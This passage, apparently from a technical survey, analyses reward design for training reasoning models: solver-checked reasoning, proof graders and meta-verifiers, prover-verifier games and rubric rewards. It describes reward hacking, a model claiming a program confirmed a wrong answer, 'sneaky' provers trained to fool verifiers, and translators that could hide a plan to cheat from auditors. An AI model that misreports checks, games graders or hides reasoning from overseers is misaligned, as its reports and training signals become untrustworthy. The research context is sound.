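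One question is how elasticity, the responsiveness of demand to price, changes as we move up and to the left along a straight demand curve. The policy describes two points on the curve, the second with a higher price and a lower quantity, and has Z3 search for a case in which elasticity doesn't rise. Z3 finds none, which proves that elasticity always rises.

The policy first learned this format by imitating 14,117 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the programs and predicted their output. Cao and colleagues discarded examples whose actual output they couldn't reconcile with the prediction. This filter catches programs that behave unexpectedly, but not programs that test something other than what the prose claims. GRPO training on 3,525 difficult questions followed, with a reward in tiers:

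| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Endless repetition, a timeout or more than six program runs | −8 |
| No extractable solution, a solution over 512 tokens, or four to six program runs | −6 |
| Well-formed, wrong answer | at most 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Well-formed, right answer | at most 1 + 3 = 4 |

The two lowest values come from the pseudocode. The formula in the main text gives −9 and −3 instead.

Two of the deductions sound like penalties on long reasoning, but neither measures the length of the trace. "Excessive verbosity" means that the solution extracted from the output exceeds 512 tokens. Whole responses averaged around 3,000 tokens during training, so the limit can't apply to them. "Length discrepancy" compares the length of the final answer, â, with that of the reference answer, a*:

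$$0.04 \times \min\big(|\text{len}(\hat a)-\text{len}(a^*)|,\ 10\big)$$

For the prime problem, an answer of "3" would lose no reward and "p = 3" would lose a little, no matter how long or nested the reasoning was. GRPO could still magnify that small loss when every answer in the group is right.

The limit on program runs is a greater danger to elaborate reasoning. In the pseudocode, a correct solution that runs a fourth program gets −6, although the notes on the settings describe a deduction of only 0.5 for each extra run. Arguments with many cases are most likely to need a fourth run.

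The reward also does not prevent bad logic from being rewarded. Cao and colleagues describe their method as penalising logical fallacies, but the formula has no term for Z3's results. A language model compares the final answer with the known one, and a well-formed solution with the right answer can earn 4 even if it fails every check. Text C would also earn 4. In effect, the reward depends only on the answer and the format, and the checks help only by giving information to the policy as it writes.

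Rewarding successful checks would not be a simple fix, because the policy writes the checks and could test trivial claims, and it can also ignore the results. An earlier version of Cao and colleagues' method required a check after every step. Asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, the model argued for 81, although the answer is 27 = 8 + 9 + 10. Its program tested an irrelevant equation and printed "disproved", but the model claimed that the program had confirmed 81. Making the checks optional substantially improved results in mathematics.

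They also report that solvers disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with right answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. The difference suggests that such checks carry some information about the logic, but translation errors may explain part of both figures.

The table gives the average score of the seven-billion-parameter model on six tests of logic, mathematics and science.

| Training data | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
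|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| Prose with programs | 49.8 | 51.9 |

Most of the advantage was present before reinforcement learning began. The programs also do calculations, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of checking logic from the benefit of having a calculator. The prose-only model is also a weak baseline, because the standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 43.7.

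The advertised gains over earlier methods, 10.4% for the smaller model and 14.2% for one with 14 billion parameters, are relative. In absolute terms, they are 4.9 and 7.3 points. SimpleTIR, another method that runs programs, scored 49.4 with the smaller model, which reduces the lead at that size to 2.5 points.

### A grader for ordinary proofs

A grader that reads mathematical prose doesn't need a translator. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one, which they call the verifier, and used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs, the generator. The verifier looks for problems in a proof and then gives it one of three scores:

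- 1 if the proof is complete and every step is correct and clearly shown
- 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap, or doesn't address the problem

Text A should get 1 and Text C should get 0. Text B should also get 1 for its logic, but a verifier could deduct half a point because its steps aren't "clearly" shown. The generator is also told to write solutions that are easy to follow, so this reward is meant to depend partly on presentation.

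Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's training reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians' score. A verifier could still earn the full reward if it gave Text C the correct score of 0 but reported an arithmetic error that isn't there. A verifier that learns to report nonexistent errors may also report them in valid proofs.

### Checking the objections

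Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether each objection is real and whether the objections justify the score. It rates the verifier's analysis 0 if every objection is baseless, 0.5 if only some are or if the analysis has other faults, and 1 otherwise. The verifier's reward becomes

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

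Suppose the verifier's only objection to Text B is that p + 2 might equal 3, which is prime. The meta-verifier finds the clause "which is larger than 3" in the text and rates the analysis 0. The product is then 0, so the verifier receives no reward for the objection. With this reward, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, those ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to increase them.

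This protection does not cover missed errors. The meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept any analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier that passes Text C therefore gets a perfect R_meta and loses its reward only because its score differs from the mathematicians'.

In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced the human scores. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier upholds or rejects, by majority, every analysis that reports a problem. A proof gets a low score only if the meta-verifier upholds at least k of the analyses that gave it the lowest score. It gets 1 if no objection is upheld. Otherwise, the developers discard it or send it to an expert.

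Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier raises a baseless objection to a valid proof in 5% of its analyses. Over 64 independent analyses, the chance of at least one such objection is 96%. If the review lets through only a tenth of them, the chance that at least one remains falls to 27%. The chance that at least two remain is 4%, so with k = 2 the proof would rarely get a low score.

The generator writes a proof and then assesses it by the same rubric. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

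$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and the second term rewards an accurate self-assessment.

| Verifier's score | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, names the real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, reports no fault | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, names the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, reports no fault | 0 |

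Admitting a fault therefore always pays better than hiding it, provided that the verifier notices the fault.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Because human experts judged the final proofs, the results are good evidence that the system's most confident verdicts seldom reward bad logic. They don't show how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

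### Measured errors of proof graders

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error, rejecting valid proofs and accepting wrong ones. Experts marked 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models, and various models then judged the same proofs.

| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% |
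| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |

None of these graders was good at both tasks. In a closer analysis, 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections were due to excessive strictness. It often treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. A reward based on its verdicts would therefore penalise many valid proofs for their presentation.

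Some strict rejections are harder to classify as right or wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a grader that caught all 10 invalid proofs in a small set and passed eight of the 11 valid ones. One of the other three divides by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero. The human expert had assumed they were positive, as specialists usually do.

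A language model used as a grader can still reject valid proofs written in simple formal notation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 called all 247 valid proofs wrong, and GPT-5.2 called 12% of them wrong.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of the training data.

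| Version | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and its reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| Difficult proofs added | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| More valid proofs added | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it catch bad proofs but hardly reduced its wrong rejections. The meta-verifier here compares those reasons with an expert's analysis, so unlike DeepSeek's it can also penalise missed errors. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs, which had been scarce because experts had marked mainly difficult cases, greatly reduced wrong rejections. With so few test proofs, small differences in the table mean little, but this one is large. A developer who wants to protect nested proofs should probably include many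 valid ones in the training data.

The last row also shows a limit of repeated grading. If the eight passes made independent mistakes, all of them would accept a valid proof only about 19% of the time, since 0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19. The actual figure was 79.4%, so the verifier must reject mostly the same valid proofs on every pass. If it tends to reject proofs written in a particular way, running it again won't help, and the 4% in the example above is too optimistic.

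Developers already use proof graders to provide rewards. *QED-Nano* (2026) first trains a four-billion-parameter model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then applies GRPO with scores from gpt-oss-20b, a grader chosen partly for its speed. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the trained model scores 40.0% on a set of olympiad proofs, and 56.9% with a procedure that merges many attempts and uses about 22 times as many tokens. These scores show that the model can write good proofs, but not how often the grader misjudged proofs during training.

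Optimising a proof against a grader can also make the remaining errors harder for that grader to detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes solvers that revise a flawed proof in response to a grader's comments until the grader judges it largely correct. A grader with a different source of labels may be less vulnerable. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader of ordinary prose on labels grounded in Lean, and rewards it for both the share of correct steps it passes and the share of wrong steps it catches. A grader trained this way would lose reward for rejecting the valid steps of Text B, provided the translation into Lean had preserved their scope.

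## Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Most proof graders learn from proofs marked by experts, and a policy trained against such a grader can find errors that the grader misses. A *prover-verifier game* searches for these errors during training by rewarding a model for writing wrong solutions that the grader accepts, then trains the grader to reject them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 models on grade-school mathematics. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, and used a small language model as a stand-in for the human reader.

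### The roles and the reward

The small model, called the *verifier*, reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the answer is to be right. A much larger model, the *prover*, writes the solutions, and its prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

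The game is designed to achieve *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier accepts the solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but only for an idealised prover that can give any solution to any problem. Real models are not guaranteed to reach that outcome.

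"Correct" here means that the final answer matches a known one, so Text C counts as a correct solution.

Training runs in rounds of two phases:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier in both roles.

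Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. Let a be +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A helpful solution that scores 2 above average receives a reward of 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. The rewards are reversed for a sneaky solution with the same score.

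Kirchner and colleagues also tried an alternative reward that equals the verifier's score if a solution fits its role and −2 otherwise. The table applies both rewards to the three texts and the wrong answer D in the helpful role, using invented verifier scores that average 0.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Main reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Text B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
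| Text C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2 |

If the small verifier finds Text B hard to follow, this valid proof gets the same main reward as a wrong answer, a flat −1. A wrong solution that scored 0.2 above average would even do better, with −0.2. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the flat −1 departs from their theory, but they kept it because putting convincingness ahead of correctness worked better in training.

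### How the sneaky prover trains the verifier

Like a reward model, a verifier can learn to reward any sign of fluency that usually accompanies right answers. The sneaky prover raises its own reward by putting that sign into wrong solutions, which then enter the next round's training data labelled as wrong. Once the sign is equally common in right and wrong solutions, it no longer helps the verifier predict correctness, so the verifier has to use something else, such as the arithmetic.

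The wrong solutions that fooled the verifier changed accordingly. One early problem asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% are sold. A high-scoring wrong solution discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculates about the seller's relatives and ends with 40%.

In a problem from a later round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons, buy 3 and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, which leads to an answer of 4 gallons and $100 each.

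To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them. These attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood every attack for the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two of the three attacks still worked on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. The tests covered only a few kinds of attack, so they don't establish soundness.

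The verifier can also learn to recognise which role wrote a solution instead of checking it. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart almost perfectly from superficial features. By the last round, its accuracy was close to chance. Under the alternative reward, the two roles remained easy to distinguish and the verifier didn't improve steadily. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these two results are connected. The reward that treats Text B more fairly therefore produced a less reliable verifier, although they may not have found the best settings for it.

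The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The sneaky prover exposes false rewards, but no role in the game is rewarded for finding false penalties, where the verifier rejects a correct solution.

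### Results with human checkers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with a reward based only on whether its answers were correct. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, though its answers stayed correct. Unlike the disputed study of illegible traces, this experiment doesn't depend on an outside host.

Seventy-five people then had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Excluding four who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People judged the answer-only prover's solutions more slowly and less accurately as its training went on. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but no easier, and far more of them were right.

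These results depend on the time limit, so a valid proof that takes two minutes to check would count as illegible. Text B might be such a proof for many readers.

There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect. It comes from a month-long pilot in which all 10 participants saw the early rounds first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend.

### The legibility tax

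The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the answer-only prover, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the answer-only prover.

Part of the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions, may come from making the prover find the answer and explain it in the same text. Exploratory work can help the prover but make the solution harder to check, in which case the reward discourages it. Sharing one set of parameters between the helpful and sneaky roles may add to the loss. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly as a side effect of training the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic, and suggest letting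 one model reason freely while a second turns the result into a readable proof.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* on answers alone, then froze it. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

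The translator writes four versions of each solution. Let v′ be the verifier's score for a version, rescaled so that the four scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A faithful translation that changes the solver's answer earns −2. The table shows the reward for four translations that keep the answer, using illustrative scores.

| v′ | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
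|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is right, the most convincing translation gets the highest reward. When the solver is wrong, the two more convincing translations still always get a higher reward than the others, because with four versions v′ can't exceed 1.73, so −v′ stays above −2. The reward therefore trains the faithful translator to make a wrong solution moderately convincing and doesn't reward it for exposing the mistake. Only the verifier's own training protects the reader in such cases, because both roles are then trying to trick the verifier, as Kim and Lee note in their proof about the game.

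The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 school problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation, so the legibility tax had almost disappeared. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

This accuracy shows mainly that the translator can copy, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The more important claim is that the translations are easier to check, but there is little evidence for it. Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers. They found that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured.

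Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but the gap of almost 35 points is not a good measure of the tax, because they changed several details of the original method and stopped after four rounds. They also point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low accuracy.

The separation also leaves the solver with no incentive to disguise its reasoning, because its reward never depends on how its trace reads. This fits the purpose of OpenAI's guideline against showing traces to automated graders, and Kirchner and colleagues gave a similar reason for preferring a translator.

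### Measuring legibility to weaker models

Neither game measures how legible the traces of existing models are. The partial-trace test by Roytburg and colleagues does, using a measure called *transfer utility*. If μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the trace, the main score is the average

$$U = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x), \qquad X = \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}$$

U would be close to 0 if a weak model succeeded only after reading the whole trace, and about 0.5 if its accuracy rose steadily from 0 to 1.

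The table ranks the 12 models tested on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model ranked 1 for length has the shortest traces.

| Model | Transfer rank | Accuracy | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 70% | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 2 | 58% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 70% | 11 |
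| QwQ-32B | 4 | 51% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 57% | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 64% | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 49% | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8 | 53% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 76% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 10 | 68% | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 81% | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 12 | 62% | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and the most concise models write the least useful traces. The evidence on length is good, with a correlation of +0.68 between trace length and transfer utility. A length penalty could therefore make a policy's reasoning harder for a weaker model to use.

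The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The reported correlation is −0.39 across the 36 combinations of model and test, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer. The correlation between the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, and it is about +0.27 without the two gpt-oss models, so the conclusion depends heavily on one family of models.

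A high score can also come from stating the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only portions that didn't yet contain the answer, Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on mathematics and from second to ninth on science. Their second score measures how evenly the points of first success are spread along the trace, which guards against giving everything away at the start.

They suggest that transfer utility could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. That would be risky for judging logic, because the score measures whether a reader reaches the right answer, not whether the argument is valid. A transfer reward would probably favour Text C, which gives p = 3 in its second sentence, over Texts A and B, which name the answer only after the proof.

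### A bad argument or a limited reader?

A weak model may reject a solution because the argument fails or because the model can't follow it. For example, it could accept Text A and reject Text B because it has trouble with nested sentences. *Trust but Verify* (2026) says more generally that a language-model verifier near the limit of its competence can reject valid arguments and miss flawed ones.

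Roytburg and colleagues' experiment helps show how much the judgement of a trace depends on the model reading it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert a single error into correct traces and carry it through to a wrong answer. Three weak models then judged whether traces were fully correct. The table averages the share of wrong traces each model caught and the share of correct traces it passed, so guessing scores 50%.

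| Weak model | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 86.5% | 64.6% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.2% | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 55.9% | 52.2% |

Llama did worse than guessing on mathematical traces that the other two judged accurately, so its failure there is little evidence about the traces. In science, all three were close to guessing. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, since a reader can't check a claim about chemistry from the trace alone if the trace relies on facts the reader doesn't know. More explicit reasoning would not necessarily help.

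These figures give the signal factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is twice the average share minus 1. As a source of reward, Phi-3-Mini would have J = 0.73 in mathematics but only 0.14 in science. Llama's J in mathematics is −0.20, so training on its verdicts would on average favour wrong solutions.

How reliable a checker's rejections are also depends on which model produced the trace. In the logic test with inserted errors, 93% of the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Phi-3-Mini rejected were wrong, compared with only 13% of the Qwen3-8B traces it rejected. Phi-3-Mini caught a similar share of the wrong traces from each model, so it seems to have rejected far more of Qwen3-8B's correct ones. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because a trace with the right answer can still contain a bad argument.

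A rejection by one weak model is therefore poor evidence that an argument is invalid. The rejection is stronger evidence if the model identifies a specific error and a stronger model confirms it. If the stronger model finds the argument sound, the solution shouldn't lose reward for its logic, though it may still need to be presented more clearly for its audience.

### What a translator could hide

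A translator can remove a false penalty by turning Text B into Text A, because the weak reader then gets the same argument in plainer words. It can also turn Text C into Text A. The final answer is 3 in both, so the translation counts as faithful under Kim and Lee's definition, even though the solver never gave the remainder argument. This helps a user who wants a valid proof. But if a developer rewarded the solver with the verifier's score for the translation, the solver would get full marks for an argument the translator supplied.

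A translation can also drop reasoning that the solver gave. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, people borrow 42 books from a library one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator keeps both steps. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives 126 for the second day and states the answer 168 without the addition.

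The sneaky translator from the same round also gives 42 and 126, then answers 126. The two texts differ mainly in their last line, and a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right. This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter translation can keep the right answer while leaving out the step that most needs checking.

A stricter condition would require the translation to preserve the solver's steps as well as its answer. But only a reader who can follow the original solution could check this, and the translator was meant to make such a reader unnecessary. A strong model could compare the two, but its mistakes would then lead to unfaithful translations being accepted or faithful ones being rejected.

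A clean translation can also mislead auditors. If a trace contains a plan to cheat on a test, the translator can omit the plan and still produce a correct, readable solution. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, as they define it, from an account of how the model reached its answer. To learn how the solver reached its answer, an auditor still has to read the original trace, however hard it is to follow.

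## A combined reward and the tests it should pass

An answer check is reliable but rewards Text C. A judge that reads the argument may catch Text C but can also misread Text B. A developer can use both, and the rule for combining their scores determines which mistakes affect the policy's training. Under OpenAI's guideline, the judge would read only the written solution, not the trace.

### Adding and multiplying

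Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the judge's score for the argument, from 0 to 1. The simplest rules are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,q, \qquad R_{\text{product}} = a\,q$$

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes Zou and colleagues' version of the sum, in which q is the average step score from a process reward model.

Suppose the judge misreads Text B as invalid, correctly rejects Text C, and approves a well-written solution D that ends in the wrong answer "3 and 5". With λ = 0.5, the rewards are:

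| Solution | a | q | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Text C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum rewards Text D's good style as much as Text B's right answer, a fault it shares with the German consistency formula. The product gives Text D nothing, but it also cancels Text B's whole reward for a single misreading. GRPO turns both columns into the same advantages, +1.73 for Text A and −0.58 for each of the others.

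The rules differ most on hard questions. If all four answers are wrong and the judge approves one of them, the sum gives that answer an advantage of +1.73, while the product gives every answer zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the general form of this difference for length scores. Under the product, an output's reward differs from the group average by

$$a\,(q-\bar q) + \bar q\,(a-\bar a) - \mathrm{cov}(a,q)$$

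The product multiplies the judge's deviation q − q̄ by a, so the deviation drops out for wrong answers. Under the sum, the deviation always has weight λ. But when every answer in a group is right, the product reduces to q and protects Text B no better than the sum does.

### The SAIL-RL experiment

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, tested a product on a model that answers questions about images:

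$$R = 0.9\,(R_{\text{judge}} \cdot R_{\text{think}} \cdot R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

R_judge is 1 if the policy correctly decides whether the question needs extended reasoning. R_think is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether the logic is sound, whether the facts are right, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The table compares the product with a plain average of the same three scores and with an answer-only reward, on tests of visual mathematics, visual logic and general knowledge.

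| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 | – |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

The average did about one point worse than ignoring the reasoning. Shu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a gap this small could be chance. The tests measure only final answers, so they don't show how often the judge rejected sound reasoning.

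Shu and colleagues describe the product as a logical AND, but averaging the three verdicts makes it less strict. If the judge misreads the logic of Text B but passes it on the other two checks, R_think is 2/3 and the reward is 0.7 instead of 1. Text C would probably also get 0.7, because its logic fails but its facts are true, and for the third check the judge is told to assess only whether the answer matches the reasoning, however bad that reasoning is. If the misread proof is grouped with three fully approved solutions and one wrong answer, its advantage is −0.17.

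The instructions for the logic check make such misreadings more likely. The judge must fail any reasoning with "even a single, minor flaw" and check for self-contradictions, which a proof by contradiction produces on purpose. Still, the model scored higher on LogicVista when trained with yes-or-no verdicts (63.8) than with graded scores (59.4). Shu and colleagues say this is because judges can't reliably tell a 0.7 from a 0.8.

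Adding scores together can also work. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trains models to find the best explanation for a set of evidence, using a reward that adds two process scores to correctness. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1% with both process scores and about 50% with either one alone. All three versions beat a reward based only on correctness.

Other designs protect right answers by guaranteeing them part of the reward. In *StructReward* (2026), a right answer whose steps all fail the process check still earns 0.35, while a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies several factors but limits how far each kind of bad step can lower the product, so no single kind can reduce it to zero. Both designs limit the damage when the judge misreads, but neither checks whether the judge was right.

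### Deductions only for confirmed errors

A stricter rule lets the judge lower the reward only if it quotes a faulty step, states the error, and a second check confirms it:

$$R = a\,(1-\delta e)$$

Here e is 1 for a confirmed error and 0 otherwise, and δ is the size of the deduction. With δ = 0.5, Texts A and B each earn 1 if the second check rejects the objection to Text B. Text C earns 0.5 and Text D earns 0. The advantages are +0.90 for A and B, −0.30 for C and −1.51 for D. DeepSeekMath-V2 already uses a similar check on objections to train its proof grader.

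A judge's reasoning needs checking even when its verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. The study counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, so some of these critiques may have identified real faults that the human critique didn't mention.

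Suppose the judge objects to 20% of valid solutions and 80% of invalid ones, and the check upholds 10% of the baseless objections and 90% of the real ones. The rule then penalises 2% of valid solutions and 72% of invalid ones. If a fifth of the right answers rest on invalid arguments, 90% of the deductions are justified, but that share falls to 42% if only 2% of the right answers do. A developer may therefore do better without a judge on questions whose answers are hard to reach by accident.

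The second check should also use a different method, such as recomputing a value or finding a counterexample, because a grader that checks the same argument again tends to repeat its mistakes. Training should use Dr. GRPO or a similar method, so that a small penalty applied by mistake stays small.

### When nobody knows the answer

Without a known answer, the developer has to replace a, because leaving it out would give full reward to an empty text, which contains no errors. A common replacement is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. If b is the weighted share of criteria met, the reward becomes b(1 − δe). For the prime problem, one criterion could be that the solution shows p = 3 works, and another that it gives a reason which excludes every other prime. A solution can meet both with any valid method and any wording.

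*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all disagreed. In 36% of them, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related claim. A judge that can produce the remainder argument could make the second error with Text C by filling in the missing proof. Limiting each criterion to one claim and requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets it should reduce these errors.

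A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. When a strong judge was used in training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of it at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every output in a group, so the rewards stay comparable. On science questions, dropping about half the criteria gave a score of 57.4% from an independent judge late in training, compared with 50.4% under the full rubric. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. A developer who adopts this method should probably never drop the validity criterion, because Text C would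 earn full reward whenever that criterion was missing.

### Four versions of each solution

Before training, a developer can test the judge on solutions in four versions, plain or elaborate and valid or invalid. All four should end in the right answer, so that the judge has to assess the argument. For the prime problem, Texts A, B and C supply three versions. The fourth needs Text C's argument in the style of Text B, with a central sentence such as this:

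> Suppose that the pattern, which fails at 5, 7, 11 and 13, returned at some larger prime. Since primes become steadily rarer as numbers grow, the pattern cannot return, so the supposition contradicts itself.

The scores below are invented.

| | Plain | Elaborate | Change from elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Invalid | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Margin | 0.60 | 0.10 | |

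Elaborate wording lowers the valid argument's score by 0.20 (the false penalty) and raises the invalid argument's score by 0.30, so the margin between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.10. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15, the judge would score the invalid argument higher about 32% of the time when the wording is elaborate and about 0.2% of the time when it is plain.

Simpler tests would miss the problem. The average effect of elaborate wording is only +0.05, because the two changes nearly cancel. This judge would also score 100% on a test of ranking accuracy, because it rates both valid versions above both invalid ones.

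*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), whose easy and hard pairs were used earlier to compare corrections for style, is the published benchmark most similar to this test. It contains right and wrong responses in three styles each, and compares every right version with every wrong one. But the wrong mathematics responses have wrong final answers, so they don't test for arguments like Text C. The short versions are also summaries, which may leave out a step the argument needs.

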